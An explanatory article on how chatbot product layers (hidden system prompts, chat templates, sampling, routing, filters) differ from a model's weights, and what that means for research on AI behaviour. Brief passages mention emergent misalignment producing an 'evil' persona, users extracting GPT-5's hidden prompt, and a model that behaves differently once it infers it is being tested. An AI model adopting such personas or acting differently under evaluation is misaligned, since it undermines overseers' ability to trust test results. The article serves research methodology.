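# Separating the Model from the Product System When Studying AI Through Apps and APIs

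## What happens between a prompt and a reply

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini consists of a large language model and the ordinary software around it. The model is a trained neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and gives a probability for every token that could come next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers fixed by training. The product system is everything else the provider runs around the model, such as instructions placed before the user's words, filters, memory, web search and the page that displays the reply.

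Researchers who want to know how "GPT" or "Claude" behaves can rarely study the model alone. Most of them either type into the chat app or write a program that uses an API (application programming interface), the provider's channel for other people's software. The program sends requests to an endpoint, a named address that returns a model's replies. The app and the API are two access surfaces, and each puts different software between the researcher and the model's weights. So when a study finds that a model refused a question or lost track of a conversation, the cause may lie in the weights or in something around them. Researchers can also run a local copy of a model with open weights, which the developer has published for download, but they then have to supply the surrounding software themselves.

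Suppose someone asks "Is it safe to take ibuprofen every day?" twice, once in a chat app and once through a bare API call, a request that holds little more than a model name and the question. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, divided these two routes into nine layers for an audit of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their layers, with what an outsider can set or see at each:

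| Layer | Chat app | Bare API call | Outsider's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Input handling | Text box, perhaps some preprocessing | Structured request that the developer writes | Sets the text on both routes; cannot see preprocessing |
| 2. Account and routing | Account, subscription tier, test group, feature flags | Account behind the API key | Chooses account and tier; cannot see test groups or internal routing |
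| 3. User context | Custom instructions, conversation history | Messages that the developer writes | Sets all of it in the API; can switch off the visible features in the app |
| 4. Provider instructions | Hidden system prompt | None by default | Neither sets nor normally sees them in the app; can add instructions in the API |
| 5. Inference settings | Provider's defaults | Some exposed parameters | Sets the exposed ones in the API; at most picks a mode in the app |
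| 6. Serving software | Scheduling, batching, caching, perhaps separate machines | Similar parts, perhaps under other policies | Neither |
| 7. Weights | Model chosen in the app | Closest documented model name | Chooses a name; cannot confirm what stands behind it |
| 8. Tools | May start automatically | None unless requested | Sets them in the API; can usually, not always, disable them in the app |
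| 9. Output processing | Formatting, citations, possible filters | Raw response object | Sees the result; cannot see every change made before it |

The steps run only roughly in the numbered order, and some can repeat. A safety filter can act on both the prompt and the reply, and a tool can send the process back to the model several times before anything reaches the screen.

### Getting the question in

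Input handling is relatively easy to match, because researchers can send the same plain text through the app and the API. If a study avoids attachments and images, the main remaining concern is preprocessing in the app that outsiders can't see.

The effects of a user's account are harder to control for. The app identifies the user and their subscription, and it may have put them in a test group that gets a different version of the product. An API request includes a key that identifies the caller's account. A researcher can keep the subscription and settings constant and repeat the question from several accounts, but the app doesn't show which test group an account is in. Some products also use a router, software that chooses at this early stage which of several models, and therefore which weights, will answer a request.

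### What the model reads

In the app, the model may receive more than the ibuprofen question. If the user mentioned a stomach ulcer last week, the product's memory feature may have kept a note of it. Adding that note to the prompt can completely change the answer without any change to the model's weights. Neumann and Singh give an invented example of this kind in *Caught in the Cascade*, in which someone writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed" to a mental health chatbot. The memory layer adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a layer of therapeutic guidelines responds to the work theme, and a safety filter escalates the case as possible burnout. Testing the model alone would show that it can recognise distress, and testing the application would show the escalation, but neither test would show how one led to the other. They also point out that even the companies and professionals who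 configure such layers typically see only their own part.

The developer or provider can also place a system prompt, which is a set of instructions, before the conversation. The chat apps that Wang and colleagues studied have hidden system prompts, while a default API request has none. Researchers can paste publicly circulating copies of these prompts into an API call, but Wang and colleagues warn that the copies may be incomplete or out of date. A developer using the API can also write her own system prompt, so that she knows its contents.

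Software also has to supply the conversation. A model keeps no memory between calls, and answering a question does not change its weights. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* has the developer send the full history every time. If our user follows up with "And with coffee?", the next request must contain the ibuprofen question, the first reply and the new question. Otherwise the model receives only the new question. The app resends the history without showing the user, and this adds to the number of input tokens. In Anthropic's examples, a request with a single greeting uses 12 input tokens, and a later one that repeats the greeting, adds the reply and asks something new uses 30.

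The conversation history therefore need not be true. Anthropic lets developers include replies that Claude never gave, and the model continues from them as it would from any other text. A developer can also write the start of the model's next reply. In one of Anthropic's examples, the developer asks for the Latin for "ant", offers three options and begins the assistant's reply with "The answer is (". The output is limited to one token, and the model adds the letter C. Users can't do this through a chat app's text box.

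Providers now offer to store the conversation history. OpenAI's API lets a developer refer to a previous response by its identifier, and Anthropic has a trial feature, message threads, that stores a conversation until five minutes after its last request. Storing the history this way does not give the model a memory, and OpenAI still bills all the earlier tokens in the chain as input. OpenAI's *Text generation* explains that the API's separate field for instructions applies only to the current request. If a developer sets it only on the first turn and chains the second turn by identifier, the model doesn't receive those instructions on the second turn. A study of whether a model "forgets" its instructions in long conversations could mistake these missing instructions for forgetting.

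All of this has to fit into the context window, the maximum number of tokens that a single request can use, including input, output and any reasoning tokens. The limit for one 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o is 128,000 tokens. For a conversation to continue after it outgrows the window, software has to drop or condense the older parts.

### Chat templates

So far the request is a list of messages, each with a role such as "system", "user" or "assistant". The model cannot take a list, so a chat template converts it into one token sequence. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company behind the widely used Transformers software library, gives an example in which the system message is an instruction to talk like a pirate and the user message is a question about how many helicopters a human can eat. For a model called Zephyr-7B, the template writes a marker for the system role, the pirate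 instruction and an end marker, then a marker for the user role, the helicopter question and another end marker. It ends with a marker for the assistant role and nothing after it. The model continues the sequence, as it always does, and because the text stops where an assistant's answer would start, the continuation is an answer.

If the template leaves out that final marker, the model may continue writing the user's message. Templates also differ between models. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B share a base model, but Mistral's template, unlike Zephyr's, marks the start and end of user messages and has no marker for the assistant. Hugging Face warns that the wrong markers make performance drastically worse and that duplicated ones can also hurt it. Someone who runs a local copy with a faulty template would therefore measure the effects of the fault and might well report them as a weakness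 of the model.

Callers don't normally see the template a hosted model uses. OpenAI has documented the one for gpt-oss, its family of open-weight models, and it contains more than role markers. The basic recommended sequence opens with a system message that states an identity ("You are ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI"), a knowledge cutoff, the current date and a reasoning level. The text most people call the system prompt goes into a separate "developer" message after that. When callers reach gpt-oss through an API, the host handles this format, so a "bare" call containing only the ibuprofen question may well reach the model with a name, a date and a reasoning level attached.

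The reasoning level also shows that the nine layers are less separate than they look. It appears as a setting in an API request, alongside temperature, but in gpt-oss it is a line of text in the system message, and the model processes it like the rest of its input.

On later turns, the software edits the conversation history it sends to the model. gpt-oss writes out its reasoning before its answer, and OpenAI instructs developers to remove that reasoning from the history once the model has given a final answer, except for reasoning that involves tool calls. So the model receives "And with coffee?" along with its earlier answer about ibuprofen, but without the reasoning that produced that answer.

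### Computing the reply

The model now has its sequence. For each token in its vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them, it computes a raw score, and a standard formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the raw score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which controls how evenly probability is spread across the tokens. Separate software, the decoder, picks one token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. A long answer takes hundreds of these steps, and since each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next step, one different token early on can lead to a different answer.

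*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example in which a customer service program has four possible actions: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, or deny the request. The model's raw scores for these are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, looking up the order has a probability of 0.637 and denial 0.019. Halving the temperature changes these to 0.869 and 0.001, while doubling it changes them to 0.453 and 0.079. A customer's chance of being denied therefore rises from about one in a thousand at the low setting to roughly 8 per cent at the high one, even though the model's weights and raw scores are the same.

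A temperature of zero would require dividing by zero, so software usually treats it as a special case and always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Greedy decoding gives the same output every time if the weights, input and numerical conditions are the same. Sampling does too if the experimenter also fixes the state of the pseudo-random number generator, the algorithm used to simulate chance. Calling language models random is therefore a little imprecise, because the randomness enters in the decoder.

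Through the API, a researcher can set some of this, depending on the model. For example, Anthropic's *Models overview* noted in 2025 that Claude Opus 4.1 would not accept a temperature together with top-p, a setting that restricts sampling to the most probable tokens. In the app, the provider chooses, and the user can at most pick a mode. Different modes may use the same model: as API counterparts for two options in Google's app, "Gemini 3 Flash Fast" and "Gemini 3 Flash Thinking", Wang and colleagues used a single model with its thinking level set to low and to high.

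Researchers cannot guarantee the "same numerical conditions" through either an app or an API. Providers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the mix of requests in a batch can slightly change the probabilities before sampling. Hydari and Iqbal note that fixing the random numbers usually cannot remove this variation in a managed service. Caching, numerical precision and the choice of machines also belong to this sixth layer, which outsiders can neither set nor observe.

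An outsider can choose a model's weights only by name. Some names denote a snapshot, a version that is meant to stay fixed, and others are aliases, which the provider can point to a newer version. For example, claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 is a snapshot, and claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent snapshot of that version. In 2025 Anthropic typically moved its aliases within a week of a new release, so a study that used an alias for a month could have tested two models without any change to its code. From the 4.6 generation on, however, Anthropic treats names without a date, such as claude-sonnet-4-6, as fixed snapshots, and it describes the belief that they move as a common misconception.

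Anthropic has also stated that models with the same snapshot date are identical on every platform. That may be accurate, but customers have to trust that it is. The API's reply includes a model name, but that is a label from the provider and doesn't confirm which model ran. The app provides less information, because providers generally do not reveal which exact version produced a response. Wang and colleagues matched each app model to an API name using documentation, public release information and the names on the screen, and they call the matching approximate.

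### Tools and the finished reply

In an app, a question about ibuprofen may trigger a web search. The model writes a search request, the software runs it and adds the results to the token sequence as another message, and the model continues from there. The final answer then depends partly on what was on the web at the time. A bare API call involves no tools unless the developer asks for them. Wang and colleagues could switch tools off in the ChatGPT and Claude apps. Gemini's app had no switch for web search, so they asked the model not to search in a sentence placed before each question. This was a reasonable workaround, but it also changed the prompt.

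The model's output is still not what the user sees. gpt-oss labels each part of its output with a channel. When asked "What is 2 + 2?", it first writes a few words of reasoning in a channel that OpenAI advises developers not to show to users, then writes "2 + 2 = 4" in the channel meant for display. An app may filter the displayable part before presenting it with formatting and perhaps citations.

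The API returns a structured record containing the text, the token counts and a stop reason, which shows whether the reply ended naturally, reached the length limit or was a refusal. For refusals, Anthropic adds the category of policy that triggered them. If an answer about ibuprofen breaks off after two sentences, the API caller can look up why. The app's user sees only what the app displays, and may be unable to tell whether a filter cut the answer short or the model simply wrote a brief one.

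## What the experimental subject could be

Because there are so many layers between a prompt and a reply, researchers can easily misidentify what they tested. Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023) asked a language model to answer political questionnaires as itself, as an average Democrat and as an average Republican. They ran the questions 100 times in random order and reported "robust evidence" that ChatGPT favoured the Democrats in the US, Lula in Brazil and the Labour Party in the UK.

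In AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the study hadn't tested ChatGPT. It had used text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model that did not run in ChatGPT. The choice had some logic, since OpenAI had said that ChatGPT came from its GPT-3.5 series, which included text-davinci-003. But that model had never refused any of the study's 62 political questions, while ChatGPT mostly declined to give an opinion when Narayanan and Kapoor asked it the same ones. With GPT-4 it refused 52 and answered 5 directly, and with GPT-3.5 it refused 33 and answered 24.

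The prompts differed too. The study packed dozens of questions into one prompt and required one of four answers to each. When Narayanan and Kapoor also insisted on a multiple-choice answer, both versions of ChatGPT answered directly about 80 per cent of the time, so much of the gap came from the wording. They also reported that Colin Fraser had swapped the order in which the average Democrat and the average Republican appeared in the study's prompt, and that the model's "own" answers then agreed with the Republicans most of the time. Fraser's result is arguably a bigger problem for the study than the mistaken name, because it would undermine a claim about text-davinci-003 as well.

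None of this shows that ChatGPT was neutral, and Narayanan and Kapoor didn't claim that it was. They thought the study provided little evidence of liberal views in ChatGPT's replies to users, though they thought it might well be possible to find some. The evidence needed depends on what "ChatGPT" refers to.

### Five candidates

A researcher who writes that "the model" leans left could have any of these subjects in mind:

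| Subject | What the researcher holds fixed | A claim it could support |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | One set of weights, while she varies the rest | "This network leaned left under all 40 sets of instructions we tried." |
| The weights with a sampler | Weights, exact token sequence, temperature | "Given this input at temperature 0.7, it agreed in 62 of 100 runs." |
| An endpoint under a stated configuration | Model name, instructions, exposed settings, dates | "In March, calls to this name without a system prompt mostly agreed." |
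| A product on a given date | App, subscription, visible settings, day | "Subscribers who asked this on 3 March mostly got a refusal." |
| A character or conversation | One transcript | "In this conversation, the assistant came round to the user's view." |

A claim about the weights is the most ambitious. A researcher can't observe a trait of the weights directly, because every input includes instructions and a format. She has to infer the trait from behaviour that persists when she changes them. She should preferably use a local copy, where she can also read the output probabilities directly instead of sampling.

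A claim about an API endpoint is more modest than a claim about the model itself, and another laboratory can at least send the same requests. A claim about a product goes out of date quickly, but it is usually what a school or a regulator needs. A single conversation can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens.

Motoki and colleagues collected data on an endpoint under one peculiar prompt but drew a conclusion about a product. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three levels of bias, which also belong to different subjects. Stereotyped word associations, such as those between occupations and genders, most likely come from the first stage of training and so are in the weights. Expressed opinions change so much with the prompt that Narayanan and Kapoor doubt there is any one thing to measure. They consider the bias that appears in ordinary use the most important, and it depends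 partly on what people ask, which outsiders don't know.

### The reply as a draw

All five subjects fit into one expression:

P(reply | prompt, weights, instructions, context, route, filters, numerics, date)

This is the probability of a particular reply given everything to the right of the bar. "Instructions" covers the system prompt and anything similar that the provider adds. "Context" covers earlier messages, stored memories and tool results, and "route" covers whatever a router has chosen. "Numerics" covers the sampler's settings, precision and batching. The date stands in for unrecorded changes, such as an unannounced update. The terms overlap a little, because a route can determine which weights produce the reply.

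Each reply is one draw from this distribution. Someone with a local copy can set nearly every term. In a chat app, a researcher sets the prompt and notes the date, and what she then measures is an average over the terms she can't see:

P(reply | prompt, date) = Σ P(h | prompt, date) × P(reply | prompt, h, date)

Here h is one combination of hidden settings, and the sum runs over all the combinations in use.

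To illustrate this averaging with invented numbers, suppose a provider is testing two hidden system prompts, A and B. Its model refuses a certain political question 10 per cent of the time under A and 60 per cent under B. If 70 per cent of users get A and the rest get B, the refusal rate in the app is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 60 = 25 per cent, which is not the rate under either prompt. If the provider then gives B to 70 per cent of users and A to the rest, the rate rises to 45 per cent. A study comparing the two periods would find that "the model" had become more cautious, although its weights had not changed.

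Comparisons between companies can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a rival's model refuses 15 per cent of the time under prompt A and 70 per cent under prompt B, more often than the first model under either prompt. If the rival gives B to only 10 per cent of its users, its app refuses 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 70 = 20.5 per cent of the time, less than the first app's 25 per cent. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox.

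Repeating the question a hundred or ten thousand times would give a more precise estimate of the 25 per cent but would not reveal that it is a mixture.

Even a researcher who can see the system prompt may find that there is no single "model effect" to report. Here are invented refusal rates for two more models:

| | No system prompt | Company's system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 20% | 60% |
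| Model Y | 40% | 30% |

Without the system prompt, Y refuses 20 percentage points more often than X. With it, Y refuses 30 points less often. An average that weights the two conditions equally has Y refusing 5 points less often than X, while one that gives 60 per cent of the weight to the condition without the prompt shows no difference. Each average is correct only for its own mix of conditions, so none of them is a general difference between X and Y. Statisticians call this dependence on the prompt an interaction, and it is sensible to report all four refusal rates. Real systems can behave this way. Wang and colleagues found that two ChatGPT models swapped places on a bias benchmark between the API and the app.

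If Y had refused 20 points more often in both columns, we could have called it a difference between the models, at least across those two conditions. Some traits may be that stable. Neumann and Singh cite research in which larger models were harder to shift from their core behaviours and preferences, and take this as a sign that there are limits to how much the surrounding layers can change replies.

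### A call without a system prompt

An API call with no system prompt removes much of the product, and researchers often treat it as a view of the model itself. But having no instructions is still one value of the instructions term, and the host's chat template may add an identity and a date anyway, as the format for gpt-oss does.

Post-training matters more here. A network first learns to continue all kinds of text, and post-training then makes one kind of continuation the default. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes the result as a persona, meaning that the model predicts what a helpful AI assistant would write unless something in the input points elsewhere. Anthropic, for instance, guides Claude's post-training with a written constitution that sets out a character and its values. One developer can therefore use training to produce much the same manner that another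 would request in a system prompt. Leaving the system prompt empty removes only the requested manner, so comparing the two that way is a little unfair.

Beckmann and Butlin also discuss emergent misalignment, in which further training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes a model to adopt a broadly "evil" persona on unrelated subjects. A researcher who queried such a model without a system prompt could correctly attribute the persona to its weights, but she would still be studying the product of that training rather than a more basic model.

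The format of a request can also trigger trained behaviour. Narayanan and Kapoor guess that the model never refused the prompt in the political study because OpenAI had trained its models to follow strict output formats, which other programs rely on. If they are right, the terse multiple-choice prompts that researchers often send through an API produce a kind of compliance that people seldom see in ordinary chats.

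Still, an empty system prompt is a good baseline. It is easy to describe and repeat, and the default persona it brings out is a real product of the weights. But replies given with an empty prompt are no more authentic than those the same weights give under a company's instructions.

### Testing the model and testing the product

The argument for testing models is that it gives the experimenter control. If she holds every term but one fixed, a change in the distribution of replies must come from the term she changed, and another laboratory can check the result. API tests give up some of that control but are much easier to run at scale than tests of an app. Wang and colleagues, who tested apps, describe app audits as brittle and hard to reproduce, and warn that a platform's terms of service may forbid the automation these audits need.

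The case for testing products is that people use them. ChatGPT alone has more than 900 million weekly users, and very few of them send bare API calls. Wang and colleagues describe the problem as one of *context validity*, or whether a measurement from one evaluation environment holds in another. They draw on Schmuckler's 2001 account of ecological validity, the extent to which a test predicts behaviour in real settings, and take three dimensions from it: the input, the task and the context of the interaction. A benchmark could use real user questions and a realistic task but still fail on context because the researchers sent everything through an API.

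On this definition, no score has context validity in general. A score from a bare endpoint may predict the behavior of a hospital's tool that calls the same endpoint with short instructions, but predict the chat app's behavior poorly. Likewise, a careful audit of the app would not establish how the hospital's tool behaves. Wang and colleagues conclude that API results describe the API configuration tested, and that extending them to a product requires evidence that they carry over.

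Neumann and Singh use a mental health chatbot to illustrate how tests of the model and tests of the application can both overlook the layers in between, which they call the "missing middle". Researchers mostly study these layers one at a time, but in a product the layers act one after another, and some can override others. For example, OpenAI's "chain of command" ranks the platform's rules above a developer's instructions, and a developer's instructions above a user's. Someone who had measured each layer separately could still be wrong about how they work together, just as the row for model X doesn't predict the row for model Y.

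Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, treat these interactions as an object of study in their own right. They use "cascade" to mean the cumulative effect of components that feed into one another. They borrow the image of a blended soup. If it tastes off, nobody can remove the ingredient responsible as they could from a salad, and the fault may lie in the combination. What counts as one component depends on who is looking. An outside auditor sees a content moderation service as a single component, while its own engineers see a model, filters and review queues. "Filters" is a single term in the expression above mainly because outsiders can't see inside it. Open weights help only partly, since the software around an open model can remain closed.

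This is a conceptual argument, and its main example, the mental health chatbot, is invented. It shows that cascades can happen and that the usual audits could miss them, but not how large they are. If interactions between layers were small in most products, testing the layers separately would be nearly good enough. Providers can also separate the layers better than outsiders can, because they can switch components on and off. Neumann and Singh accept that some components remain separable, and they want audits of whole systems to complement tests of models.

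### What a user talks to

Philosophers have written most about the last candidate, the character or conversation. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) separated language models from the systems that embed them and warned against seeing those systems as more human than they are. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan et al., 2023) proposes treating a chatbot's behaviour as role play, so that people can use ordinary words such as "knows" and "thinks" for the character without attributing human characteristics to the network that plays it. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) applies the same idea to chats about machine consciousness. On this view, "I am afraid of being switched off" is a line that suits the character, and a researcher should be slow to read it as the network's report on its own condition.

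In the abstract of his Simons Foundation seminar, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers describes what users talk to as virtual entities bound to the memory of a conversation. In his paper of the same name, he reaches this view by ruling out alternatives. As Beckmann and Butlin summarise it, he rejects the model because it is an abstract object, doesn't change during a conversation and behaves wildly differently from one context to another. This last reason is close to the problem with averages above. He also rejects the hardware, because one conversation can pass between servers in New York, Texas and California while each server handles many others.

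That leaves the *virtual instance*, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, whichever machines it runs on. But a product can also change models partway through a conversation. Chalmers therefore settles on the *thread*, a series of instances in which each receives the conversation's history from the one before. He attributes only "quasi-beliefs" to it. In the passages quoted in Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), a system quasi-believes something if it can be interpreted, from its behaviour, as believing it, and Chalmers concedes that by this standard a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has quasi-beliefs about the flat. This undemanding standard is convenient for experimenters, who can report what a chatbot quasi-believes without first deciding whether it has a mind.

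Others define the subject differently. The philosopher Jonathan Birch holds that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step to the next, and that the persisting conversation partner is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model draws on far more than the transcript, because it generates each new token using vectors it computed for all the earlier ones. In Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized open model, the prediction at token 101 uses 64,000 such links (8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier positions). They argue that this favours the virtual instance over the thread, even where a product switches models. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) instead locates the mind in the character and treats the network as a simulation engine.

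Congdon doubts that any of these boundaries is firm. Some networks send each token through a different subset of their weights, and one could in principle alternate two models token by token and still get coherent text. Beckmann and Butlin make a fair reply to the first case: all tokens still pass through the same attention layers. Congdon's other objection is harder to dismiss. If a user tells the assistant to play a villain, its quasi-beliefs reverse immediately, and a belief that one sentence can reverse doesn't predict much outside that conversation.

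These disagreements affect how many subjects a researcher counts. Suppose that a chatbot defends one opinion for four turns, a router then passes the conversation to another model, and the fifth reply takes the opposite view. If the subject is the thread, it changed its mind, but if the subject is the virtual instance, a second subject took over and neither changed its mind. In either case, the five replies are not independent observations, because each reply after the first was generated with the earlier ones in context. To estimate how often such reversals happen, the researcher has to start many separate conversations.

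## Developers' documents on hidden instructions and prompt rewriting

Anthropic and xAI publish some of the hidden instructions that their chatbots receive, so anyone who notices a trait in Claude or Grok can check whether the company asked for it in those instructions. OpenAI publishes rules about whose instructions its models should follow, but it has mostly kept its own hidden instructions private.

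### What each company publishes

Anthropic posts dated system prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps and keeps older versions online. According to its index page, *System prompts*, Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt for current models, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats, including those with search turned on, use unpublished versions. Updates to these prompts do not apply to the API.

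The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* that Anthropic had published most of the prompt but not the instructions for the model's tools, which had leaked. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a comparison of AI companies by a non-profit, lists the same omission. Willison (2026) regretted in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that Anthropic also publishes no prompts for Claude Code, its programming tool, or Claude Cowork, its tool for office work.

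Willison found a further gap in the published prompts. The one for Claude Fable 5 had a rule about ending conversations with abusive users. The one for its successor, Fable 5.1, did not, yet the model could still describe such a rule in detail. According to the model's replies to Willison, Anthropic adds further blocks of instructions for whichever features are switched on, such as memory or file creation. This account could be partly invented, but it fits with the tool instructions that leaked in 2025.

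xAI keeps the prompts for its Grok chat assistant, and for the Grok account that replies to people on X, in a public repository. It started doing so in May 2025, after someone changed the X account's prompt without authorisation. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) called this a first for a frontier AI company, but Anthropic had been publishing prompts since August 2024. A copy of xAI's Grok 3 file that Volcengine (2025), a Chinese cloud platform, reposted is a template in which some sentences appear only if search or memory is on. Someone who has the whole file still has to work out which of its sentences a given user's chat included. Nor is the public record always complete. In July 2025 xAI blamed a failure of Grok partly on a line that Willison couldn't find anywhere in the published history.

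| Company | What it publishes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dated core prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps | Versions for chats with web search, tool descriptions, prompts for Claude Code and Cowork |
| xAI | Prompt files for the Grok assistant and the account on X | At least one line that it later blamed for a failure |
| OpenAI | Rules on the authority of instructions, notes on some changes | ChatGPT's system prompts (as of July 2025) |
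| Google DeepMind | No prompts for its frontier systems (as of July 2025) | All of them |
| Meta and DeepSeek | Model weights, which let any host write its own prompt | Prompts of their own hosted services (as of July 2025) |

OpenAI does announce some changes. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) has an entry for 22 January 2026, titled "5.2 Personality System Prompt Update", which describes a more conversational default personality for GPT-5.2 Instant. The entry does not include the new prompt, but its title shows that the system prompt changed. On 10 February OpenAI announced that the same model had become more measured in tone in both ChatGPT and the API, but did not say what it had changed. A researcher who noticed both shifts could attribute the first to the system prompt but would have to leave the cause of the second open.

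### What one published prompt dictates

The newest prompt in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian-language page that gives the prompts in English, dates from 9 November 2026. Many of its lines could pass for research findings about Claude:

| What a researcher might report | What Anthropic's prompt contains |
|---|---|
| "Claude is warm and curious." | Claude uses a warm tone and is intellectually curious. |
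| "Claude has a sense of its own dignity." | Claude deserves respectful engagement and needn't apologise to people who are needlessly rude. |
| "Claude keeps its politics to itself." | Claude is cautious about sharing opinions on contested political topics and can decline to. |
| "Claude is balanced, even when it agrees with a position." | After writing a persuasive case, Claude adds opposing views, including for positions it agrees with. |
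| "Claude won't help security students." | Claude does not write or explain malicious code, even for education. |
| "Claude is careful with children's medicines." | Claude asks for age and weight if it has neither, and gives no dose from memory. |
| "Claude knows which model it is." | The currently selected version is Claude Opus 5. |
| "Claude knows where its knowledge ends." | Claude's reliable knowledge ends in May 2026. Software fills in the current date. |

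The political instructions matter for questionnaires like the one Motoki and colleagues used. Anthropic lets Claude decline to give a yes-or-no or one-word answer on contested issues and explain why a short answer would be inappropriate. If Claude refuses to tick "agree" or "disagree" in the app, the refusal is therefore poor evidence of how the model would respond without those instructions. The malware rule is even more clearly about the product, because Anthropic has Claude explain that such work isn't allowed in claude.ai "even for legitimate purposes". If the person asking about daily ibuprofen mentions that it is for a toddler, Claude in the app should ask about age and weight, and someone could easily mistake this for clinical judgement acquired in training.

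Still, finding an instruction in the prompt doesn't prove that it caused the behaviour. Post-training may have already produced the same trait, and Anthropic may have written the instruction to reinforce it. Researchers can test this by removing the instruction. Willison did this informally with Claude 4 Opus, whose app prompt named the exact model. He reported that through the API, the model described itself only as Claude, an AI assistant created by Anthropic. This was only one reply, but it suggests that the exact name came from the prompt. In a broader comparison for Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the safety instructions in the claude.ai prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests relative to the API without a system prompt.

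A behaviour can also continue after the instruction that supported it is removed. The prompt for Claude 3.7 had short instructions for well-known trick questions, such as how many times the letter R occurs in "strawberry". O'Reilly took these to be "hotfixes", temporary patches until Anthropic could fix the problem. Anthropic dropped them from the Claude 4 prompt, and Claude 4 answered the strawberry question correctly without them. If O'Reilly's reading is right, the app's correct answer came from the prompt in one generation and from training in the next.

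Comparisons over time have to account for changes to the prompt. On 19 November 2025, Anthropic added a line about Claude being "deserving of respectful engagement" to the prompts of Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which were already in service (Willison, 2025). A psychologist who had insulted Sonnet 4.5 in the app in early November and again in December might have reported that the model's self-respect had grown, even though its weights had not changed.

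When a new model arrives, both the weights and the prompt usually change. When Anthropic moved from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, it added a long section to the prompt against reproducing song lyrics. Willison suspected a connection with a lawsuit by music publishers, reported a few days earlier. Someone who compared the two models in the app would find the newer one stricter about copyright but couldn't tell from that whether training had contributed.

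### Instructions that outrank the API developer's

Moving to the API gets rid of the app's prompt, but not necessarily of the provider's instructions. OpenAI sets out its full chain of command in the Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. In the October 2025 edition by OpenAI (2025), it has five levels:

1. Root: fixed rules in the Model Spec, which no message can override.
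2. System: rules that only OpenAI can supply, and that may vary with the product or with the user's age.
3. Developer: instructions from OpenAI's API customers.
4. User: instructions from the person in the conversation.
5. Guideline: defaults that context alone can override.

An API customer's system prompt therefore ranks third. OpenAI also writes that it may insert system messages into a developer's input, and that developers "may not be aware of the existence or contents" of these messages. Likewise, in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI writes that developers cannot override root and system rules. OpenAI's summary of its latest announced update to the Spec, in August 2026, mentions no change to the order.

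The Spec describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully follow it. The Spec shows that an API call can contain a hidden message, but researchers also need to know whether their own calls contained one.

In August 2025, users found evidence that API calls to GPT-5 included hidden instructions. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, Willison (2025) asked the model for the current date through the API, with no instructions of his own, and got the right answer. When he added an instruction to speak French, he got the right date in French. A model can't learn today's date from training, so something must have added the date to the request, and Willison's instruction did not replace it.

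The evidence for the rest of the message is weaker. Willison published a text that another user, Tommy Hughes, had recovered from GPT-5. It contained the date, a statement that the model was an assistant accessed through an API, and a "desired oververbosity" of 3 on a scale from 1 to 10. It also contained the line "Juice: 64", which users read as a setting for the amount of reasoning. Willison couldn't confirm the text but suspected it was accurate, because similar wording had leaked from ChatGPT before. GPT-5 also described its verbosity to him as about 3 out of 10.

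These lines may come from GPT-5's official API settings for verbosity and reasoning effort, which Durner describes. OpenAI may pass the values of these settings to the model as text, as it does with the reasoning level in gpt-oss. Even so, a caller who set neither would be studying GPT-5 under an instruction to be fairly brief.

*TO OPENAI* (2025), a post on OpenAI's developer forum from the same month, quotes a message with the same date and nearly the same opening. The quoted message then instructs the model to avoid Markdown (a simple code for headings and bold type), mathematical notation and tables unless someone asks for them. If the quotation is accurate, a study of GPT-5's "natural" writing style through a bare API call would have partly measured OpenAI's preference for plain text.

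A date that the provider adds to the prompt can interfere with an evaluation. *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations* (2026) describes a developer's test, in February 2026, of a scheduling program that needed a fixed date. He told four models to behave as though the date were 6 February. GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models complied. GPT-5 mini answered 12 February and said that it had followed the system message, which conflicted with the developer's instruction. A score on the scheduling task would then depend partly on how each model resolves conflicting dates. A model that notices the conflict may also infer that the scenario is a test and behave differently as a result.

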